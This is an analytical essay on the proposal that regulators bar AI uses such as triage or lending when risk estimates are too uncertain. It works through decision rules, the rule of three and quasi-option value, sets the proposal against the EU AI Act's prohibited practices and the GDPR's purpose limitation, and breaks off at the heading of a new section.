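# Barring AI uses whose risks are too uncertain: the case for purpose limitation, the EU's prohibited practices and sector-specific risk levels

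## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Purpose limitation is a proposal that regulators bar artificial intelligence (AI) from a particular use, such as deciding who gets a loan, when estimates of the risk are too uncertain to rely on. Regulators would act without waiting for the estimated risk to reach a worrying level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers the idea in three sentences of a paper more than seventy pages long.

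The paper comes from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and most of it is about the most capable general-purpose models and dangers such as help in making biological weapons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies had promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would count as intolerable, and 27 countries and the European Union had announced that they would work on thresholds too. Raman and four co-authors wrote for the people in companies, governments and outside organisations who had to do this work. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only capabilities that somebody could misuse. They widened it after a workshop that December because they had come to think that the most likely harm would build up slowly as AI systems were used in critical domains. One of their examples is large-scale discrimination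 by algorithm, and the wider scope brings in healthcare and lending.

The proposal takes up three sentences under the heading "Purpose Limitation", in a list of advice on handling uncertainty. Raman and colleagues call for caution where uncertainty about risk could interfere with decisions to deploy a model in a high-impact area "like healthcare or financial lending". They write that regulators can disallow certain uses when risk estimates are highly uncertain, "before critical risk levels are reached". They compare this with the lists of forbidden uses in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and in an October 2024 White House framework for national security agencies. They add that the approach would work especially well if regulators set risk levels for each sector.

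An AI use qualifies for this kind of bar only if failure would hurt people badly and the estimate of its risk is very uncertain. The timing is the contentious part, because the regulator acts while the best available estimate is still below the level that would ordinarily call for action. The approach is related to the precautionary principle in law, under which authorities may act against a serious possible harm before science has proved it.

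### Risk, estimates and uncertainty

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Raman and colleagues use the same two components. A house fire is less likely than a paper cut, but most people rightly insure against fire because it could ruin them.

A risk estimate is a measured or judged value for a risk, together with the range of values that the evidence leaves possible. For example, an insurer might estimate that a cellar will flood once in fifty years, but not be surprised by once in twenty or once in two hundred. Ranges can be much wider. Raman and colleagues mention a Gryphon Scientific study which estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The top of that range is about 23 times the bottom, and critics disputed the assumptions behind it.

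From here on, uncertainty means the width of such a range when it comes from missing knowledge rather than chance. A commuter who has taken the same train for ten years may know that it runs late one day in five, but she still cannot say whether it will be late tomorrow, and more years of travelling would not help. If she moves to a new town, she does not know whether the trains there run late one day in five or one day in fifty, but a few months of travelling would tell her. Only this second kind of ignorance counts as uncertainty here, because more evidence can reduce it. A regulator can compare a well-known failure rate with a limit even if individual failures are unpredictable.

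The upper bound is the highest value of a risk that is still compatible with the evidence at a stated confidence, usually 95%. Suppose someone eats thirty meals at a new restaurant and never falls ill. The obvious estimate of the risk per meal is zero, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 9.5%, because at that rate the chance of thirty meals in a row without illness would be 0.905^30, or about 5%. After three hundred such meals, the estimate is still zero, but the upper bound falls to about 1%.

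Raman and colleagues describe two ways for a developer to check a model's "uplift", the extra ability it gives its user, against a threshold. The developer can check whether the mean is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. If diners will accept at most one illness in twenty meals, the restaurant with thirty good meals passes on the mean but fails on the upper end. Purpose limitation is a proposal about cases like this, where the mean is below the threshold but the upper end is not.

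An interval from a test can also understate the uncertainty, because it covers only what the testers sampled. Raman and colleagues point out that the error rates promised by one family of statistical guarantees for AI models hold only when new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. If a hospital's patients differ from those in the test data, its risk is more uncertain than the published interval suggests.

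### Critical and intolerable levels

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which concern how much harm may follow. A risk threshold might state that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They regard risk thresholds as more principled. Raman and colleagues see the appeal, but object that the risk estimate for rare or novel events may be a very broad range, which makes it hard to tell whether the threshold has been crossed. Their purpose limitation is one way for a regulator to respond to that uncertainty.

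They define two levels of risk. At the intolerable level, a use or a model is not acceptable at all, and in their view no benefit can make up for the risk. The critical level is distinctly lower, and a risk reaches it with any "substantial" increase, meaning one that is more than merely detectable. They argue that the levels should vary by sector. For example, a model with even the lowest level of risk of privacy breaches can be unsuitable for sensitive health or voter information but still acceptable in other sectors.

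The example is a good argument for setting separate risk levels in separate sectors, but barring uses because their risks are uncertain needs its own argument. The health ministry rejects the model because it tolerates very little risk to patients' records, even though the risk here is low and, as far as the description shows, known to be low.

The two levels are also less distinct in the paper than their definitions imply. Raman and colleagues advise setting the working threshold for intolerable risk at roughly the "substantial" level, to leave a margin before risks become "severe". Read literally, this puts the threshold for intolerable risk at the critical level. The charitable reading is that reaching the critical level should trigger a warning, so that risks never reach the intolerable level.

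For healthcare and lending, it matters more that the paper states the bar twice, in different terms. Its case study on misinformation recommends disallowing deployment in sensitive applications when tests show "high uncertainty and high risk estimates" and the balance of risk and benefit cannot justify it. The Purpose Limitation passage does not require a high risk estimate or an unfavourable balance of risk and benefit. A tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency might have a low estimated risk, a very wide range around that estimate and large possible benefits. A regulator could bar it under the Purpose Limitation passage but would have to allow it under the case study. The dispute is over tools like this one, which look fairly safe on thin evidence, because few people would object to barring a tool that looks dangerous, is poorly understood and does too little good to compensate.

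The rest of the paper treats the sectors only briefly. In their table of recommended thresholds, Raman and colleagues discuss credit scoring and healthcare under discrimination, and warn that a scoring model could deny members of some groups financial opportunities on a large scale. Their proposed threshold is crossed when the model's measured results on bias tests exceed accepted industry standards and lead to a substantial disparity in outcomes, so wide uncertainty alone would not trigger it. They also argue that industry should not set risk tolerances alone, because appetites for risk differ between sectors, types of institution and countries. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair may be a catastrophe in a poorer one. Apart from a few reliability figures borrowed from medical devices, they do not work out numerical levels for either sector.

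### The same name in data protection law

"Purpose limitation" already has a different meaning in European law. It is a principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. The provision, as quoted in the Carter Center's collection of legal standards, requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process the data further in a way incompatible with them. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides this into two duties, to specify the purpose at the outset and to keep later use compatible with it. Further use for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible if safeguards are in place.

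Under the GDPR, an organisation chooses its purpose for using data and must keep to it. In the Berkeley proposal, a regulator rules out a purpose regardless of who chose it or where the data came from. A bank may fully satisfy the GDPR's purpose limitation if it collects income data to assess loan applications, tells its customers so, and feeds the data to a scoring model only for that purpose. A Berkeley-style rule could still bar this use if nobody knew how often the model wrongly rejected applicants.

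In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) try to extend the data protection principle of purpose limitation to AI models themselves, which often escape the GDPR because a trained model does not usually count as personal data. They would allow anyone to train, use or pass on a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. A hospital, for example, could not sell a model that detects psychiatric illness from voice recordings to an insurer for screening applicants. The rule applies when the purpose changes, regardless of how well the risk is understood.

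### The AI Act's risk categories

The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024, sorts AI into four levels of risk, largely by use. Article 5 bans the highest level, the prohibited practices, as an unacceptable risk. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gives social scoring as an example. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council added systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented, through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies may sell and use high-risk systems only if the systems meet mandatory requirements. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots have transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems such as spam filters have none. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

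The EU classes AI uses in lending and much of healthcare as high-risk and permits them with conditions. The Council lists the granting of loans in this category, and *Risk levels*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts AI for the health sector and credit scoring among the applications under strict regulation. A regulator who barred these uses because their risks are too uncertain would go beyond the law that Raman and colleagues cite as a precedent. The regulator would also be acting on different grounds from the EU's, since the Parliament and Council describe the practices in Article 5 as "particularly harmful and abusive".

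Under the Act, the provider is the party that places an AI system on the market, and the deployer is the party that uses it. If a software firm sells a scoring tool to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Most of the Act's classifications depend on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider says it designed the system for.

### Models, uses and the end of a bar

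The Act's four levels apply to AI systems, as the Bundesnetzagentur points out, and general-purpose models have separate rules. Raman and colleagues write mainly about the models and address their developers, because one large model now typically forms the core of many products, including narrow ones. A bar on uses would instead apply to the hospital, the bank and whoever adapted the model for them. Raman and colleagues give some justification for moving from models to uses. Where harm depends on the setting in which people use a model, they expect that authorities may restrict certain applications instead of halting development altogether. Somebody then has to estimate the risk in that setting, and a regulator can learn rather little from a test of a general model about its errors in one hospital's emergency department. Raman and colleagues assign the estimation of catastrophic risks to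 the model's developer, but they do not settle who should estimate the risk of an ordinary loan decision. A few months later, the same five authors turned to a different remedy, refusing the release of new models, in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025).

Raman and colleagues also do not say how wide a range counts as "high uncertainty". Width alone cannot be the test. If a regulator sets the critical level at 5%, a range from 0.01% to 1% spans a factor of 100 but stays below that level, while a range from 4% to 6% is narrow but crosses it. The proposal makes most sense if the best estimate lies below the critical level and the upper bound above it, though Raman and colleagues do not say this. This reading also requires a number for the critical level, but *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) still found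 it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

In this passage, Raman and colleagues identify the decision-makers only as "regulators". Elsewhere they cite a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also want governments to build up the capacity to check companies' claims, partly through the regulators of individual domains. A medicines agency could then assess a diagnostic tool and a banking supervisor a scoring model, and the two might interpret the same interval differently.

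Raman and colleagues also do not say how a bar ends. Their general view that developers should have to demonstrate safety with documented evidence suggests that the bar would stay until the provider had done so. A footnote directly above the Purpose Limitation passage suggests a different approach. There they write that when a confidence interval overlaps the threshold for intolerable risk, the overlap should trigger more work with a larger sample, to find out whether the true effect lies below the threshold. They do not mention a ban. The two approaches are compatible if the use stays barred during testing, but Raman and colleagues do not say so, and the combination works only where testers can gather the missing evidence without deploying the system.

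## When uncertainty justifies refusal: the argument from decision theory

Two regulators can agree on every number in a test report and still reach opposite decisions about the same medical AI tool if they follow different rules for deciding whether to approve it given a range of possible risks. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, supplies several such rules, and the case for purpose limitation depends on which one a regulator should follow.

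### Three decision rules

Suppose a provider tests a system n times and finds x serious harms. Nobody knows the system's true rate of harm, p. The regulator has set a threshold T, the highest rate it will accept. All harms in this example are equally severe, so the regulator can compare risks by comparing rates. If severities differ, the usual measure is expected risk, which *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gil Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) defines as the sum of probability times severity over all possible harmful events.

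Under the mean rule, the regulator allows the use if the best estimate is below the threshold:

x/n < T

Under the upper-bound rule, the regulator allows the use only if the 95% upper bound U is below the threshold:

U < T, where U is the rate at which x or fewer harms in n tests would have a probability of 5%

Raman and colleagues offer developers both checks and do not choose between them.

Maximin, short for maximising the minimum, works without a threshold. The regulator lists its options, finds the worst outcome of each, and takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If L(a, p) is the loss from option a when the true rate is p, the regulator chooses

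the a with the smallest value of max L(a, p), taking the maximum over every p that counts as possible

The regulator uses probabilities here only to decide which values of p count as possible. It is logically possible for an untested system to harm every patient, so a regulator who rules out no value of p will always find that allowing the system could lead to catastrophe. The 95% upper bound is one reasonable cutoff.

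### The rule of three and a triage tool

Suppose an AI tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency has a threshold of one serious harm per 1,000 uses. The provider runs 300 tests and finds no harm.

As with the restaurant meals, the upper bound is the rate p at which n tests in a row without harm would have a 5% probability, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons, many of whom were then claiming series of keyhole operations without a single death, and advised using it for samples of more than 30.

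For 300 clean tests, the rule gives 3/300, or 1 in 100, which is ten times the threshold. For 3,000, it gives 1 in 1,000. The exact figure is slightly lower, so the tool just passes, and 2,995 clean tests would have been enough. The 3 in the rule rises to 4.7 if testers find one harm and to 6.3 if they find two.

| Test result | Best estimate per 1,000 uses | Upper bound per 1,000 uses | Mean rule | Upper-bound rule |
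|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 harms in 300 | 0 | 9.9 | allow | refuse |
| 0 harms in 3,000 | 0 | just under 1 | allow | allow |
| 2 harms in 3,000 | 0.67 | 2.1 | allow | refuse |
| 2 harms in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.63 | allow | allow |

Under the upper-bound rule, the regulator refuses a tool that harmed no one in 300 tests and allows one that harmed two people in 10,000. This makes sense because the absence of harm in a small sample is weak evidence of safety. A tool with a true rate of 2 harms per 1,000 tests, twice the limit, would have a better than even chance of harming no one in 300 tests.

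All these figures assume that the tests are independent and that somebody notices every harm. The second assumption is hard to meet in triage, where a patient wrongly sent home may fall ill in another town and never be counted.

To apply maximin, the regulator also needs to know what happens without the tool. Suppose long records show that nurses working alone cause 1.5 serious harms per 1,000 patients. The tool with two harms in 3,000 tests might cause as many as 2.1 per 1,000, so a regulator following maximin refuses it, although the best estimate for the tool is less than half the nurses' rate. Now suppose nobody has kept good records and the nurses' rate could be as high as 3. The worst case without the tool is then 3, compared with 2.1 with it, so the same regulator allows the tool on the same test results. A regulator following maximin therefore tends to favour whichever option has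 been measured longer.

### When a wrong approval costs more than a wrong refusal

The simplest reason for preferring the upper-bound rule is that the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let q be the probability that the tool's true rate exceeds the threshold, A the cost of approving a tool that does, and R the cost of refusing a tool that does not. Approving has an expected cost of q × A, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − q) × R. The regulator should therefore refuse when

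q > R / (A + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the regulator refuses when the tool is more likely than not to be over the limit. If a wrong approval is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the regulator refuses when q, the probability that the tool is over the limit, exceeds 1/20. Insisting on 95% confidence that a tool is within the limit therefore roughly amounts to judging a wrong approval 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Some regulators may well believe that about some uses, but a ratio of 19 has no more mathematical basis than 5 or 50.

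To calculate q from test results, the regulator needs a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what it believed about the tool's harm rate before the tests. A common choice is the flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With that prior, the chance that the tool is over the limit is 5% after 3,000 clean tests, 42% after two harms in 3,000 tests, and 74% after 300 clean tests. The upper-bound rule is therefore justified in refusing the tool with 300 clean tests even if a wrong approval is no worse than a wrong refusal. A regulator should refuse the tool with two harms in 3,000 tests only if a wrong approval is at least 1.4 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

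This calculation depends heavily on the flat prior, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that such a prior is usually absurd when the event is rare. It implies a 50% probability that the tool harms more than half of all patients. Their main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk might be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old. Winkler and his colleagues instead use a prior whose mean is the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times as high. After the 167 patients, their mean estimate is 0.022% and their upper bound is 0.11%, below the old agent's 0.15%. A regulator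 using the old agent's risk as its threshold would refuse the new agent on the first analysis and allow it on the second.

The second analysis is better if its prior fairly reflects what is known, but its result depends mostly on that prior. The fitted curve puts about 80% of the probability on a risk below 1 in 10,000 before any patient has received the new agent. Radiologists may have good grounds for such confidence because they have used similar substances for decades. The provider of a new kind of AI tool would like regulators to be equally confident about it, but they have much less reason to be. An upper bound that ignores prior beliefs therefore makes more sense for new systems than for slight variants of old ones.

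Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious estimate of one number can lead to a reckless estimate of another. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out how likely she was to have the disorder, her doctors needed the test's false-positive rate. Using the "conservative" upper bound for that rate gives a probability of less than 2%, because the more often a test gives false positives, the less likely any one positive is to be correct. Using the mean of the distribution gives about 5%, so a hospital that relied on the upper bound would have underestimated the baby's risk almost threefold. Regulators should therefore carry the whole range of values through the calculation and apply caution only at the end, when they weigh the consequences.

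The argument for refusal assumes that a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal. It fails when R, the harm from a wrong refusal, is also large or unknown. A wrong refusal delays a company, but in triage it also means that patients wait too long because an exhausted nurse misjudged them. If the tool with two harms in 3,000 really causes 0.67 harms per 1,000 patients and the nurses cause 1.5, then an emergency department with 60,000 visits a year will have 50 more serious harms for every year without the tool. A regulator who takes the upper bound for the tool's harms and ignores its benefits is biased towards refusal. A fairer test is how likely the tool is to be worse than the nurses. On a flat prior, that probability is about 17%, so the regulator should refuse only if a wrong approval does nearly five times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If the benefit is as uncertain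 as the harm, the probability moves closer to one half, and general caution is no longer a reason to prefer either approval or refusal.

### Waiting, and what it has to teach

A second argument for refusal holds even if harm is no worse than delay. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can lower the net benefit of an activity and so justify restricting it to some extent. In their model, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* presents it, the owners of a forest can clear it for farmland now or later. Clearing is irreversible, and the owners do not yet know how valuable the forest is. If they wait, they may find out, and can still clear it afterwards.

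The same reasoning applies to the triage tool. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to use the tool this year and next. Compared with the nurses, a good tool would prevent ten serious harms a year, and a bad one would cause fifteen more. The hospital thinks the tool is 70% likely to be good. The expected gain from using it is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 harms prevented a year, or 5 over two years, so under conventional cost-benefit analysis the hospital should go ahead.

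Now suppose that installing the tool is irreversible, because the hospital will dismiss its triage nurses and could not rehire them. Suppose also that a year of testing on old patient records, with the tool switched off in the wards, would show for certain whether it is good. If the hospital waits, it gains nothing this year and installs the tool next year only if the tool has proved good. The expected gain is 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is better than 5. Economists call the difference of 2 the quasi-option value, which is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best decision available now. This holds even if the hospital does not dislike risk, because the calculation uses plain averages.

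The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| What the hospital assumes | Harms prevented if it installs now | Harms prevented if it waits a year |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot undo the installation; tests on old records show whether the tool is good | 5 | 7 |
| It cannot undo the installation; tests on old records show nothing | 5 | 2.5 |
| It can remove the tool; only real use shows whether the tool is good | 9.5 | 2.5 |

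If the hospital learns nothing from the tests, it faces the same gamble a year later and has lost a year of expected benefit. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. If the hospital can remove the tool and can learn about it only by using it, early installation is by far the best choice, because the hospital gains 2.5 on average in the first year and then keeps the tool only if it is good.

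In this model, a decision is irreversible if it closes off later choices, which is different from causing permanent harm. A death caused by the tool is permanent, but so is a death the tool would have prevented. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy, where waiting avoids spending that could not be recovered but allows warming that could not be reversed. Permanent harm is therefore a weaker argument for barring a medical tool than it sounds. The stronger argument is that hospitals may lose the staff, skills and records they would need to return to working without the tool.

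The value of waiting is an empirical question. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

The value of information, a related but broader quantity, is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning the facts before deciding. If the hospital could learn today whether the tool is good, it would expect 0.7 × 20 = 14 prevented harms over the two years instead of 5, so the information is worth 9 prevented harms. *Information and the concept of option value*, a later analysis of the Arrow-Fisher idea, shows that quasi-option value can never exceed the value of information when the choice is all or nothing. Some of the paper's conclusions change when partial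 adoption is also possible, for example installing the tool in three hospitals out of three hundred.

Information is worth nothing if no possible finding would change the decision. For the tool with two harms in 3,000 tests, further testing could change the decision, since about 3,300 more clean tests would bring the upper bound under the threshold. This is a reason to run the tests, but it supports barring the tool in the meantime only if providers can test it without putting it into use. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* reaches a compatible result in a two-period model, where precaution is appropriate more often when research is better at reducing uncertainty. A regulator with no plan for a study that could lift the bar therefore lacks the best reason for imposing it.

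*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that if regulators can learn about harms only from real use, they generally have reason to speed up adoption rather than delay it, and more so if they can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess before people use the technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches a more cautious conclusion. In its model, society learns about the risks over time, and the best path is gradual adoption that speeds up later. As Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest combining a tax with rules that confine the technology to low-risk sectors at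 first, which comes close to purpose limitation.

The two models differ mainly in how learning works, and for a triage tool both are partly right. A provider can use old records to check whether the tool would have ranked past patients correctly. It cannot use them to find out whether nurses will check patients less carefully when the tool marks them as safe, because that happens only once nurses have the tool. This suggests barring general use until the tests on records are done, and then allowing a few closely monitored hospitals to start using the tool. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans calls not for unlimited release but for more small-scale experiments that reveal harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

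### Risk hacking

The argument so far has treated the amount of evidence as fixed. In practice the provider decides how much to collect, and it knows which rule the regulator will apply. Gil Gasiola and colleagues use "risk hacking" to mean choosing whichever definition or measurement of risk produces a convenient result. Their main example is a provider that assigns probability zero to any event that has not yet occurred in the data. Such a provider has an incentive to collect very little data, because with no observations there are no observed harms, and a probability of zero multiplied by any severity is a risk of zero.

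Suppose a triage tool has a true rate of 2 harms per 1,000 uses, twice the limit. Under the mean rule, it passes with a probability of 98% if the provider runs ten tests, 55% with 300 tests and about 6% with 3,000, so the provider has an incentive to test less. The upper-bound rule reverses this incentive. The tool cannot pass with fewer than 2,995 tests, even if none of them shows harm, and with 3,000 it passes about once in 400 attempts. A provider with too little data fails, and can lower the bound only by collecting more.

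This is a practical problem under the AI Act, because Article 6(3) lets providers of systems in the listed high-risk areas avoid that classification if they judge that their system poses no significant risk. Gil Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as putting severity before probability, but they found no specific method for calculating risk in anything from the Commission's original impact assessment to its recent guidelines. A provider could choose the upper bound, the lower bound or the bare count.

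Companies also have legal reasons not to look for risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote advice from the legal website FindLaw warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later implicate the company in court. They argue that where no law requires documentation, companies will tend to suppress records of danger. A provider that follows such advice will have no record of danger, so its system will pass under the mean rule.

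Providers could still game the upper-bound rule in other ways. A provider could run the 3,000-case test twenty times and submit only the best run. Even a tool exactly at the limit would then have a 64% chance of at least one clean run, so the regulator needs to know about every test, preferably before it starts. A provider could also redefine the event. Gil Gasiola and colleagues compare this ambiguity to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which could refer to the day, the minute or the place.

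A rate of 0.5 harms per 1,000 patients sounds low for a single use, but in a department with 60,000 visits a year it means about 30 harmed patients each year. The regulator therefore has to decide in advance whether to measure harm per use or per department per year.

The upper-bound rule is also hard on small firms. Gil Gasiola and colleagues note that small and medium-sized companies struggle most with the cost of measurement, and the rule sets the same minimum number of tests for every firm. If a doctor's check of each test case costs €50, then 3,000 cases cost €150,000, which is €1,500 per customer for a firm that supplies a hundred hospitals and €50,000 per customer for one that supplies three. Even a firm with a safe product may have to pay for far more than the minimum. A tool with half the permitted rate of harm has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a harm.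 Its chance of passing rises to 44% with 10,000 tests and 79% with 20,000. Public test collections that all providers could use would spread this cost, provided that nobody could train a tool on the answers.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle, in its strong form, forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who must refuse whatever might cause serious harm has to refuse both the triage tool and carrying on without it, because the nurses miss urgent cases too. Sunstein thinks people overlook this contradiction because they notice new risks but not familiar ones. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, also rejects strong versions of the principle and writes that "uncertainty as such does not justify regulatory precaution". But he accepts that regulators should consider society's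 aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead.

The objection is right about any rule based on the risks of a use but not its benefits, and the Purpose Limitation passage, read on its own, is such a rule. Elsewhere, Raman and colleagues ask regulators for guidance on weighing substantial risks against substantial benefits when the risks are short of intolerable. A bar imposed before risks reach the critical level falls well within that range, so by their own reasoning the benefits should count.

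A regulator who does examine both sides can still reach a decision. Maximin and the cost formula both gave a definite answer about the triage tool in each version of the example, once the nurses' errors were included in the comparison. Precaution then justifies only a modest preference for the option with the narrower range, when the averages are close and more evidence is coming.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, offer a different reply. They accept that precaution can mean losing the benefits of a new technology, but argue that where failures spread from one system to the next, the harm from intervening late often multiplies, while the losses from intervening early only add up. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing a border works best before anyone has complete information. This is a good argument about automated trading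 or power grids. It is weaker for a triage tool in a single hospital, whose errors add up patient by patient, and Kolt and colleagues themselves regard systems with few connections to others as less dangerous. The argument would be stronger if most hospitals bought tools built on the same model, because one fault could then appear in all those hospitals at once.

Gollier and Treich (2020), in *Precautionary principle*, find support for the principle in three effects known to economists, including aversion to unknown odds, but they warn that it can serve protectionism and that interested parties may exploit a lack of evidence. For example, an established supplier of triage software would have a strong incentive to claim that the risks of a newcomer's product are gravely uncertain.

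### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Much of the public argument about AI regulation concerns the same choice in less mathematical terms. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction against. They argue against the precautionary principle and against acting on speculative estimates. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

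Casper and colleagues, who quote all three, reply that the available evidence is biased and that waiting will not correct it. Companies disclose what suits them. Researchers can easily detect a language model's openly hostile statements about a group, but subtle associations are much harder to detect, so a regulator who acts only on firm findings will neglect them. A clean safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. By the method used for the triage tool, nine successes in nine flights leave an upper bound of 28% on the risk of disaster per flight.

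They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s, and point out that a prominent article in favour of evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. This history is a fair reason to be wary of the sceptics' motives, but it does not show that the risks of any particular AI use are high, and the sceptics' industry ties do not affect whether their demand for evidence is reasonable.

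The two camps are closer on purpose limitation than the tone of the debate suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is about events without precedent, whereas triage decisions happen thousands of times a day and a provider can count the errors. Casado's test compares AI with what people already use, and the nurses' record provides that comparison. On the other side, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They hold that a lack of scientific understanding is a reason to adopt process regulation at once, and they list fifteen such measures, including independent risk assessments and incident reports. They concede that the same lack can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation.

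A ban on using AI for triage is substantive regulation by this definition, so the best-known critique of evidence-based AI policy gives the ban only limited support. A duty to run 3,000 tests and publish the upper bound would be process regulation, which fits well with what that critique proposes. The remaining disagreement is about whether the provider may start selling after 300 clean tests, months before it completes all 3,000.

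## What the prohibited-use lists are based on

Raman and colleagues cite two precedents, Article 5 of the AI Act and the 2024 American framework for national security agencies, which show that governments can bar AI from particular uses. These precedents support the Berkeley proposal only if the people who wrote them barred those uses because the risks were too uncertain. One way to check is to consider how good evidence that a system was safe would affect the bar. Such evidence should end a bar based on uncertainty once the upper bound on the risk falls below the critical level, but it should not end a bar based on something else.

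### Bans that apply however small the probability of harm

Article 5 began with eight bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. That month the European Commission set out its interpretation of them in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they explain the purpose and limits of each ban in detail. The Commission describes the banned practices as violating fundamental rights "by their inherent nature", and the legislators attached no condition about probability to several of the bans.

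The ban on face scraping is the clearest case. It covers AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or surveillance cameras. Recital 43, one of the numbered paragraphs that open the law and give legislators' reasons, refers to a feeling of mass surveillance and to gross violations of privacy. Neither concern depends on how often the system makes mistakes. A database that matched every face correctly would still be illegal, and it would threaten people's anonymity more than one that confused them. According to the Commission, the ban does not cover a developer who scrapes millions of faces to train a generator of fictitious people, because nobody can use the result to recognise anyone.

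Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or personality. The Act bans it if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. An example would be a city moving a family down the housing queue because the father pays his parking fines late. The bad treatment is part of the definition of the banned practice, so nobody has to estimate how likely it is. This ban is closer to the GDPR's purpose limitation than to the Berkeley version, because part of the wrong is using data from one setting in another.

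The police may not use AI to identify people at a distance, in real time, in public places, unless this is necessary to search for particular victims, prevent particular threats such as a terrorist attack, or find people suspected of certain offences. Even then, they need authorisation from a court or an independent authority. These exceptions depend on why the police are searching. A camera network does not become more accurate when officers are looking for a kidnapped child, so the legislators must have been weighing the intrusion against the value of the search. The ban on using biometric data (measurements of the body or of behaviour such as gait) to sort people by race, politics or sexual orientation is likewise based on concerns about dignity and discrimination.

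The ban on predicting crime addresses a lack of evidence against the person being assessed. An AI system may not assess the risk that someone will commit an offence solely from a profile or personality traits, but it may support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A profiling system would still be illegal even if researchers had measured its error rate precisely, because the presumption of innocence, one of the rights the Commission lists as a basis for Article 5, does not depend on error rates.

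### Bans that depend on likely harm

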